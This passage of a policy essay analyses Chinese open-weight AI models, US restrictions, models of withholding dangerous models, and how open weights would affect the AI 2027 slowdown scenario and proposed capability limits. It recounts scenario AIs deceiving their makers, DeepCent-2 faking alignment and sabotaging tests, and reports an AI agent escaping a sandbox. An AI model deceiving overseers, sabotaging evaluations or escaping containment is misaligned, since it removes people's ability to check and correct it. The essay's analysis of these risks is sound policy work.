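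Congress has gone further, mostly in bills that had not become law by mid-October. The China FIREWALL Act, which two House members introduced on 1 October, would bar federal agencies from using or buying Chinese AI models, or software built on them. A section of the Senate's annual defence bill would make the Pentagon exclude models from ten named developers, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, and anything substantially derived from those models. Zhou expects such rules to discourage companies that want government customers from using Chinese models, even though the models stay legal for others. A rule on derivatives would also be hard to enforce, since developers have published more than 150,000 adaptations of Qwen alone and don't have to disclose which model they started from.

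The House chairmen argue for acting early by comparing Chinese AI models with Huawei's network equipment. A House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The chairmen think AI models will be harder to remove than radios on a tower. However, a company running a Chinese model on its own servers doesn't depend on Chinese maintenance and can switch to another model if a good one exists. The chairmen's first group of recommendations, on building an American alternative, therefore seems more useful than the comparison with Huawei. Congress had already advanced a bill in September to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

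By early December, the strictest new federal measure was the November rule on remote use of advanced American chips (ABC News, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, 2026). The rule may slow the next Chinese model, but it doesn't affect those people have already downloaded.

### Whether free models speed up the race or calm it

People who worry about the AI race often say that open releases speed it up by shrinking every lead. In May 2026 Amodei estimated that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous hacking skills, and Axios noted that K3 came close to the best American models only ten weeks later. This is consistent with Amodei's estimate, because K3 was close on general benchmarks but well behind on hacking. The House chairmen have a better example from September, when an American developer reported that Zhipu's newest open model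 could build complete software attacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier.

A shorter American lead doesn't show that American firms sped up in response, but there are some hints of political pressure on them to do so. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that American restrictions on data use and training put domestic laboratories at a disadvantage against foreign ones, and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, reportedly met laboratories to discuss how American open models could catch up with China's. But in the same weeks, Sam Altman of OpenAI told reporters that the industry needed to pace its work as models became more capable, and that he was open to compulsory testing before release.

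The claim about speed is also hard to reconcile with the one about profits. If free models reduce OpenAI's and Anthropic's income, those firms will have less to spend and progress at the frontier should slow, while the firms behind them speed up by building on published work. Many firms would then be close behind a slower leader. AI 2027 describes the opposite case, in which the leader's own models accelerate its research and the price of older models hardly matters.

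The American and British test of K3 in July gives little support to the hopeful claim that open models calm the race by letting each side see what the other has. The results were reassuring about hacking, but the day after they came out, Axios reported a harder White House line on China, because much of the official anger was about copying rather than ability. The reassurance also didn't depend on open weights, since the testers published their results before Moonshot released the weights.

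Tests of Chinese models can also cause alarm. When the US standards agency, NIST, found that Zhipu's model was the most capable open model yet at hacking, the House chairmen cited the finding as a reason to act. They also argue that ordinary tests may miss how a Chinese model behaves. The security firm CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek's R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe flaws when a prompt touched on subjects the Communist Party considers sensitive, according to Just Security. Access to the weights made this easier to check but did little to ease concern.

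The calming effect is also one-sided, because Chinese officials can't download Mythos the way American officials can download Kimi. In July, some Chinese officials reportedly feared that Washington would use Mythos against China.

### When withholding a model delays misuse

The dispute over the open letter is partly about whether a laboratory achieves anything by keeping a dangerous model to itself. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) argues that keeping a model private delays only the people who can't soon get something equally good by stealing or distilling the model, buying access through a middleman or downloading a foreign release.

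As an invented example, suppose a model is good at finding software flaws. Attackers who have it do $10 million of damage a month, and defenders who have it prevent $4 million of that. If the laboratory publishes the model, both sides get it at once, and the damage is $6 million a month, or $144 million over two years. If the laboratory withholds it, the damage depends on when each side finds a substitute.

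| When each side finds a substitute | Damage over two years if withheld | Effect of withholding |
|---|---|---|
| Neither does within two years | $0 | saves $144 million |
| Both do after 3 months | $126 million | saves $18 million |
| Attackers after 3 months, defenders after 12 | $162 million | costs $18 million |

Withholding a model can backfire if attackers find a substitute long before defenders do, because the defenders then go nine months without equal tools. This is plausible when the attackers are a state or a rich criminal gang, which can steal or buy access, and the defenders are hospitals and volunteer programmers.

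Commey makes the waiting times random. If a group finds substitutes at a rate of λ a year, its average wait is 1/λ years, and the chance that it still has none after *t* years is e^(−λt). His baseline rates are 0.95 for skilled attackers and 0.70 for defenders, so their average waits are about 1.05 and 1.43 years. After one year, a skilled attacker has a 39% chance of still having no substitute, and a defender has a 50% chance. Publication adds something only for those without a substitute, so if the model is equally useful to both groups, publishing it helps defenders more.

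Publication may still be the wrong choice. The opportunists in Commey's third group have little skill and would probably never find a substitute on their own, so publication gives them almost the full benefit of the model. Publication can also help attackers more than defenders. If attackers find substitutes at a rate of 0.2 a year and defenders at 1.5, publishing adds about 3.7 times as much to the attackers' expected ability after a year as to the defenders'.

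A laboratory can also give selected defenders early access and publish later. Anthropic does something close to this when it shares its strongest models only with partners who fix software. The approach works only if the defenders finish their repairs before attackers get a substitute. If repairs take two years on average and attackers need three months to get a substitute, a one-year head start succeeds about 11% of the time, and a longer one barely helps. At Commey's baseline, where repairs take about five months and attackers need a year, a long enough head start succeeds about 72% of the time.

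Commey then compared four policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Publishing with safeguards was best in 43.6% of them, early access for defenders in 31.3%, permanent control in 18.3% and publishing with minimal restrictions in 6.8%. Publishing with safeguards did well because safeguards deter some opportunists, though skilled users can remove them. These shares aren't the probabilities that each policy is right, and they depend on the range of assumptions. Permanent control was best in 32.3% of combinations when Commey widened the range and 7.7% when he narrowed it. The trends are more reliable than the exact shares. Permanent control became less attractive as attackers found substitutes faster, and more attractive as opportunists did more harm.

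Commey assumes that each group finds a substitute independently. This fits the Chinese releases badly, because a laboratory that publishes its weights supplies every group at once. On the day Zhipu's model came out, a bank's security team and an opportunistic attacker could both download it. An American laboratory therefore gains less by withholding a comparable model, because even opportunists have a substitute. But the worst case in the table also becomes less likely, because defenders get the substitute at the same time as attackers.

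The letter's signers have a strong case about models no better than the ones China already gives away, since an American firm that withholds such a model delays almost nobody. Withholding a model well ahead of those still delays others from getting its capabilities, and Mythos Preview suggests that the delay in hacking was about five months. In the invented example, that delay is worth $30 million if defenders don't need the model in the meantime.

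The same reasoning counts against a ban on Chinese models in the United States. American defenders would lose a tool and have to buy a closed one, while attackers would keep their copies. A ban would not have stopped the hackers in the House chairmen's own warning, who broke into several large banks in South Korea in the early autumn with a Chinese open-source tool running on a DeepSeek model.

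## The slowdown ending of AI 2027 when capable open weights are in circulation

When a laboratory withholds a finished model or stops building better ones, it delays only the people who can't find a substitute. In one of the two endings of AI 2027, the American project pauses to make its AI safe and still finishes ahead of China. Very few people have to agree at each step of this ending. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote it after the disastrous one, to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same starting point, and they say it is not a recommendation.

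### Who has to agree

In September 2027, OpenBrain's Agent-4 does AI research better than any person, and the company's researchers have found signs that it is secretly working against them. DeepCent is two months behind. After someone leaks the researchers' memo to the press, a committee of officials and company leaders takes over supervision of OpenBrain, and in October it votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain cuts off the copies of Agent-4 from their shared memory, questions them separately until their stories conflict, and shuts them down. Their replacement, Safer-1, reasons in English that people can check. It speeds up AI research by a factor of 20, compared with 70 for Agent-4.

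The vote to slow down binds only OpenBrain. The pause also lasts only about three months, because by January 2028 the next model, Safer-2, is about as capable as Agent-4 was in October. If Chinese firms had been publishing models four months or more behind OpenBrain's, they would not have had time to catch up.

In November the President uses the Defense Production Act, which lets him direct private industry for national defence, to shut down the advanced AI projects of the five American companies trailing OpenBrain and sell OpenBrain most of their computing power. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI compute rises from 20% to 50%. The five companies agree because their leaders get a place in the merged project. Gatlen, in a long response to the scenario on LessWrong, doubts this would go so smoothly, since Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI have enormous political weight and would probably use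 it against a merger.

Even if all five complied, the order wouldn't bind DeepSeek or Moonshot, and it would leave much of the world's AI compute untouched. In the scenario, American companies hold 70% of that compute and China holds 10%, so other countries have about 20%. Another 20% sits in American clusters that are too small, or too busy with critical work, to join OpenBrain. So about two-fifths of the world's AI compute belongs to neither project. Its owners have nothing close to Agent-4 to run on it, but they would if several Chinese firms were publishing near-frontier models.

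By December OpenBrain has lost its lead because of the pause, although it has five times as much compute as DeepCent. Chinese leaders want both sides to slow down and are considering war if they can't get that. Diplomats discuss a joint pause, a shared international project and an inspection agency, but take no action. OpenBrain pulls ahead again anyway. By February 2028 its model multiplies the pace of research by 200 and DeepCent's by 150, and American cyberattacks are slowing DeepCent by 40%. The attackers would have a dozen targets instead of a single campus if they faced a dozen separate firms, and attacking a firm's data centre would not affect weights it had already published.

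The United States and China reach a deal in July 2028. It needs the agreement of both governments, but two AIs negotiate it, Safer-4 for the Americans and DeepCent-2 for the Chinese. They agree to design a third AI, Consensus-1, whose first duty is to enforce the treaty, along with new chips that can run nothing else. Both countries then replace their old chips in stages. If one country breaks the treaty when the replacement is 30% complete, it has to fight all of the other country's infrastructure and the part of its own that already runs Consensus-1.

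In *AI 2027*, neither side has to find every hidden data centre, because a secret cluster with 5% of a country's old compute could do research at only about 5% of the old speed and would never overtake the large, monitored ones. This reasoning applies to a government trying to win the race, but not to someone who wants to hack a bank and needs only a published model and enough chips to run it. The treaty would eventually deal with this threat too, since the factories switch to making only the new chips, but in October 2028 those are still a minority of the total.

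### How long a pause could last

METR reported in November 2026 that the length of task AI models can complete half the time is doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, if open models trail by *L* months, the best closed model handles tasks 2^(*L*/3.6) times as long as the best open one. (Mozilla's smaller figure, 1.74 times for a lag of 4.4 months, implies slower growth. At METR's rate the same lag gives 2.3.)

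Suppose the leaders stop at a model that can do 40-hour tasks, and open models are six months behind. The best open model can then do tasks of about 13 hours. If its developers continue at the old pace, open models reach 25 hours after 3.6 months and 40 hours after six. A pause that open developers ignore therefore delays the public release of a model as capable as the leaders' by only about the length of the original lag.

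Here are the same lags on the scenario's calendar, with the leaders stopping in October 2027.

| Lag of open models | Difference in task length | Open models match Agent-4 in | What is happening in the slowdown ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2.2 times | February 2028 | OpenBrain has just regained its lead |
| 6 months | 3.2 times | April 2028 | OpenBrain finishes Safer-4, a superintelligence |
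| 9 months | 5.7 times | July 2028 | the two AIs agree on the deal |
| 12 months | 10 times | October 2028 | the new chips are still a minority |

In every row, anyone with enough computers could get a model as capable as Agent-4 before the treaty fully took effect. OpenBrain had switched Agent-4 off for deceiving its makers, and a firm with an equally capable model might not have noticed the same problem in its own.

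The table assumes that the followers keep their old speed, but they might slow down. Kokotajlo thinks Chinese progress largely piggybacks on American progress, and a source close to Z.ai blamed better American defences against distillation for a missed deadline. If open-weight developers went half as fast without a leader to learn from, every wait would double, and a six-month lag would give the leaders a year.

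Training also takes chips. Kokotajlo and colleagues estimate that reaching human-level performance with Agent-4's methods would take 4 × 10^27 FLOP. A laboratory with 20,000 chips like DeepSeek's would need about 19 years for that, so to match Agent-4 in six months it would need methods some 40 times as efficient. So in the scenario, a firm of DeepSeek's size couldn't keep a constant lag. Real frontier models have needed much less compute. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP. The same 20,000 chips could do that much training in about six months.

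AI 2027 first suggests that the two countries could verify a treaty by using spies and satellites to look for large training runs. To catch a run of 10^26 FLOP, inspectors would have to find a cluster of 20,000 chips, which is a fairly ordinary data centre by 2026 standards. The scenario's other methods would require more from both governments. They could switch their chips off and let inspectors confirm it, register all their best chips and fit them with sealed devices that report what they are running, or question officials with AI lie detectors, if reliable ones can be built.

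Few people could run a model the size of Kimi K3 themselves, and governments can find the companies that would host it for them and order them to stop. A determined state or a rich criminal gang could still run it privately.

Beijing could also stop the next release, using the licences it proposed in October 2026. If it did this on the day the leaders paused, the leaders' models would start the pause able to handle tasks two to six times as long as open models could, and the pause could last much longer. The gap wouldn't stay fixed, though. Moonshot built K3.1 Pro in about three months by giving Kimi K3 more reinforcement learning, and anyone with K3's weights and enough chips could attempt something similar.

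### The complaint on LessWrong and Kokotajlo's replies

A 2025 LessWrong post, whose title begins *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models*, argued that forecasters can't leave out open models. It also criticises two works similar to AI 2027, including Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, which at least explains why Aschenbrenner expects open models to fall behind. The writer generally supports open source and was not asking for rules against it. The post overlooks the one open-weights model that AI 2027 mentions in passing.

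The writer raises three concerns about open models. They are harder to make safe even when they lag, because nobody controls them after release. They also reach many more people, including governments like North Korea's that could never train a frontier model themselves. Finally, a slowdown may make things worse. In the slowdown ending, people's main protection against misuse is friendly superintelligence, which the writer calls a "superintelligent AI policeman". The longer the leaders wait to build it, the longer everyone else has to live with improving open models without that protection.

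Kokotajlo replied in the comments that the scenario has no engineered pandemic before 2028 because open models aren't yet good enough to make one unaided, and few groups want to. He said he would change his mind if he saw evidence of perhaps ten groups that would love to build such a virus and lack only the know-how an AI could supply. The writer didn't produce a list, but turned to later years. In the scenario, Safer-3 can plan the release of "mirror life", organisms built from mirror-image molecules, in February 2028, which would probably destroy the biosphere. If open models are a year behind, anybody could get such a plan in February 2029. The writer asked how a model can be terrifying in one year and not worth mentioning in the next.

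Kokotajlo answered that by then the world would have changed too much for it to matter. He thought some minor laboratory might publish the equivalent of OpenBrain's February 2027 model in 2028, though he wasn't sure anyone would. By that time, superintelligent AIs would be watching for terrorists and could limit the damage from mirror life if someone released it. A year's lag during such rapid progress "means irrelevance", he wrote. He added that he wasn't confident, that the authors had very little space, and that the writer should try a counter-scenario.

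The writer asked for the mechanism behind "irrelevance" and for research supporting it. Kokotajlo pointed to the scenario's own research on how fast AI would improve, and its numbers do provide one. OpenBrain's AIs speed up algorithmic progress about 25 times in August 2027 and 50 times in September, so in those two months the company does about 75 months' worth of ordinary research. A firm that had only the February 2027 model, which triples the pace, would need about 25 months to do the same research.

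If progress accelerates like that, open models become irrelevant to the race, and the table of lags above is far too pessimistic about a pause. Otherwise, the table is a better guide. The evidence from 2026 is closer to the second case, because open models gained on the frontier while the leading companies were already using AI heavily in their own research. That evidence isn't conclusive, since the scenario's acceleration comes later, and unreleased American models may be further ahead of open models than the public American ones are.

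Kokotajlo's answer about terrorists is also weaker for the slowdown ending than for the race, because it depends on superintelligent defenders already being at work. In the slowdown ending they arrive in April 2028, six months after the vote, and a longer pause would delay them further. He has a reply for short pauses like the one in the story, since open models couldn't improve much in six months. The writer's third point is strongest against a pause of a year or two, the length many people who want a slowdown have in mind.

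He also said that in the race ending the leading AIs would realistically launch first strikes on terrorists or rival companies that posed a real threat, though probably none would. In 2025 he was apparently thinking of minor players. If the publishers are Alibaba and DeepSeek, a strike on one of them is an attack on China, which the treaty in the slowdown ending is supposed to prevent.

Another commenter worried that governments could detect and stop a $30 billion training run, as they can detect uranium enrichment, but couldn't stop thousands of small ones. Within months of the first reasoning models, people were adding reasoning to existing models for less than $5,000. After $4,500 of further training, one small model became competitive with frontier systems at high-school mathematics, though it performed very badly at nearly everything else. This is more a reason to worry about what people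 do to strong open models than to think they could make weak ones dangerous, because a narrow gain in school mathematics is far from a dangerous general ability.

### The limits that OpenAI and Anthropic discussed

By late 2026 the companies were talking about slowing down. In June OpenAI's leaders called for an international body that could slow frontier development if necessary, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want*. In September the company paused training and testing of its most capable models after an AI agent escaped from a sandbox. On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people.

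*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) sets out two principles. The limits can loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, and a laboratory should have to show that its safeguards are adequate before it passes each limit. OpenAI argues that the rules must be shared so that cautious laboratories aren't left behind, and it says its own September pause came "at a real competitive cost".

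OpenAI suggests perplexity as a yardstick, which measures how well a model predicts text. If *p_i* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next at position *i* in a long passage, the loss is the average of −ln *p_i* over the passage, and perplexity is *e* raised to the loss. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one in four would have a loss of about 1.39 and a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A better model has a lower perplexity. Engineers measure it on the base model, before the reinforcement learning that turns it into an assistant.

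Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had published the company's own figures a few days earlier. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes him as saying that publishing them helps competitors see where OpenAI stands but that shared safety measures are more urgent. Kokotajlo thanked him and said it was more than Anthropic had shared. A METR employee was unsure that perplexity was the right measure but thought it much better than counting training compute, because so much progress now comes from using compute more efficiently.

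Anthropic answered on 4 December. Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve too and offered to work on shared measures, since both companies want to avoid AI that improves itself without human oversight. He also argued that a limit based on loss would miss much of what makes models capable, be easy to game, and push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, which loss doesn't measure.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* uses open-weight reasoning models to estimate how much holding perplexity fixed would slow progress. At a given perplexity, newer models improved on Epoch AI's capability index at 52% of the speed of the best open models overall (range 35% to 75%). If the result carries over to closed models, which Ivanov says is far from certain, holding perplexity fixed would at most about halve the speed of progress.

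If a limit cut the leaders to 52% of their normal speed and open-weight developers ignored it, a six-month lag would close in about 12 months, or anywhere from 9 to 24 across Ivanov's range. If the open-weight developers also accepted the limit, it wouldn't restrict them until they reached it six months later. By then the leaders would have made only about three months of normal progress, so the difference in task length would shrink from 3.2 times to about 1.8 and stay there, assuming task length slows as much as the index does. Even full compliance would therefore bring Chinese open models closer to the best American ones. A Chinese firm should find this limit easy to accept, but an American firm that sells access to its lead might not.

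Altman and Brockman direct their commitment at "every frontier lab", which might or might not include Moonshot, a few months behind. Kaplan describes Pachocki's idea as one in which labs would adopt the limits individually, so a company in Beijing or Hangzhou would have to volunteer. Constantin notes that OpenAI doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check, or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules.

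Open weights fit one half of the proposal surprisingly well. Outsiders have to trust the curves OpenAI and Anthropic publish, but anyone can measure the perplexity of a published base model, as Ivanov did. Open weights fit badly with the other half, OpenAI's wish to make the first threshold depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. An open model might pass if this means that people can read its reasoning, since they can still do that after the model is downloaded. But if it means that someone is actually watching how people use the model, no developer could promise that after publishing the weights.

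Anthropic's Dario Amodei offered a more immediate slowdown on 30 November. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic was delaying the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve alignment and the security of its weights. It would also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to help improve later ones. If open developers kept going, six weeks would close about two-thirds of the 64-day lag that the shortest measure gives for Kimi K3.1 Pro at release, but only about a third of the four or five months that private tests suggest. Other American companies weren't waiting, so the frontier would probably slow by less than six weeks.

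### Would a closed China be easier to deal with?

A deal with China works only if Beijing can make Chinese developers comply. In AI 2027 it can, because DeepCent runs nearly all the Chinese AI work that matters and the General Secretary controls DeepCent. If several independent firms are publishing their best models, a Chinese commitment means little unless Beijing can stop them. It probably can, without merging the firms, by refusing to license their largest models for release.

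The scenario contains a good argument against keeping weights closed. In June 2028 the Americans suspect that DeepCent-2 is only pretending to be aligned, and they offer to prove it if the Chinese let them examine the weights. The Chinese leaders suspect a trick and refuse. They run American-designed tests on their own computers instead, and DeepCent-2 passes, possibly because it had been in charge of security there and sabotaged the tests. The Americans turn out to be right, as DeepCent-2 secretly offers to betray China a month later and helps bring down the Communist Party in 2030. If DeepCent had been publishing its weights, the Americans could have examined them without China's permission.

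Real American testers do this now with every major Chinese release, but they couldn't if China closed its models. Publishing a superintelligence so that foreigners can inspect it would be a terrible idea. Giving inspectors access to the weights at a secure site would be much safer, and Kokotajlo's 2026 plan for a deal relies on inspectors from both countries. However, such inspections would require Chinese leaders to agree to what they refuse in the story, while open release requires no negotiation.

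In the race ending, two AIs strike a similar bargain. Gatlen argues that the weaker AI can't tell whether the stronger one is cheating as they design their joint successor. Used-car buyers have the same problem. They can't tell a good car from a bad one, so they offer less for both, and honest sellers leave the market. The weaker AI would likewise demand more than the stronger one was willing to give. Chinese open weights can't solve this problem, because they let the Americans check on the Chinese, who are the weaker party here, while American laboratories keep their best models secret.

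Gatlen suggests that the two AIs might prefer a lottery to a fight. Suppose a fight had a 50% chance of destroying both, a 40% chance of leaving the American AI in control and a 10% chance of leaving the Chinese one in control. They could instead agree to delete one at random, with an 80% chance of deleting the Chinese AI and a 20% chance of deleting the American one. Each would double its chance of surviving. Gatlen sees no obvious way to guarantee that the loser is really gone, and there would be no way at all if anyone had published its weights.

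Closure would therefore help most with the parts of a deal that depend on nobody else having the technology, but it would hurt the parts that depend on checking. It also becomes less useful with every open release. If Beijing had stopped publication before Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese model that outsiders could download would have been weaker, and a later order cannot undo that release.

Other countries would have to stop releasing open weights too. The President's order in AI 2027 covers the five companies trailing OpenBrain, but in 2026 the American firms releasing open weights include Nvidia and Amazon, which aren't mainly AI laboratories, and start-ups such as Reflection. Mistral, in France, also publishes models. A deal between the US and China would require Washington to stop its own companies and persuade other governments to do the same. The voluntary testing framework that the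 White House settled on in August falls far short of that.
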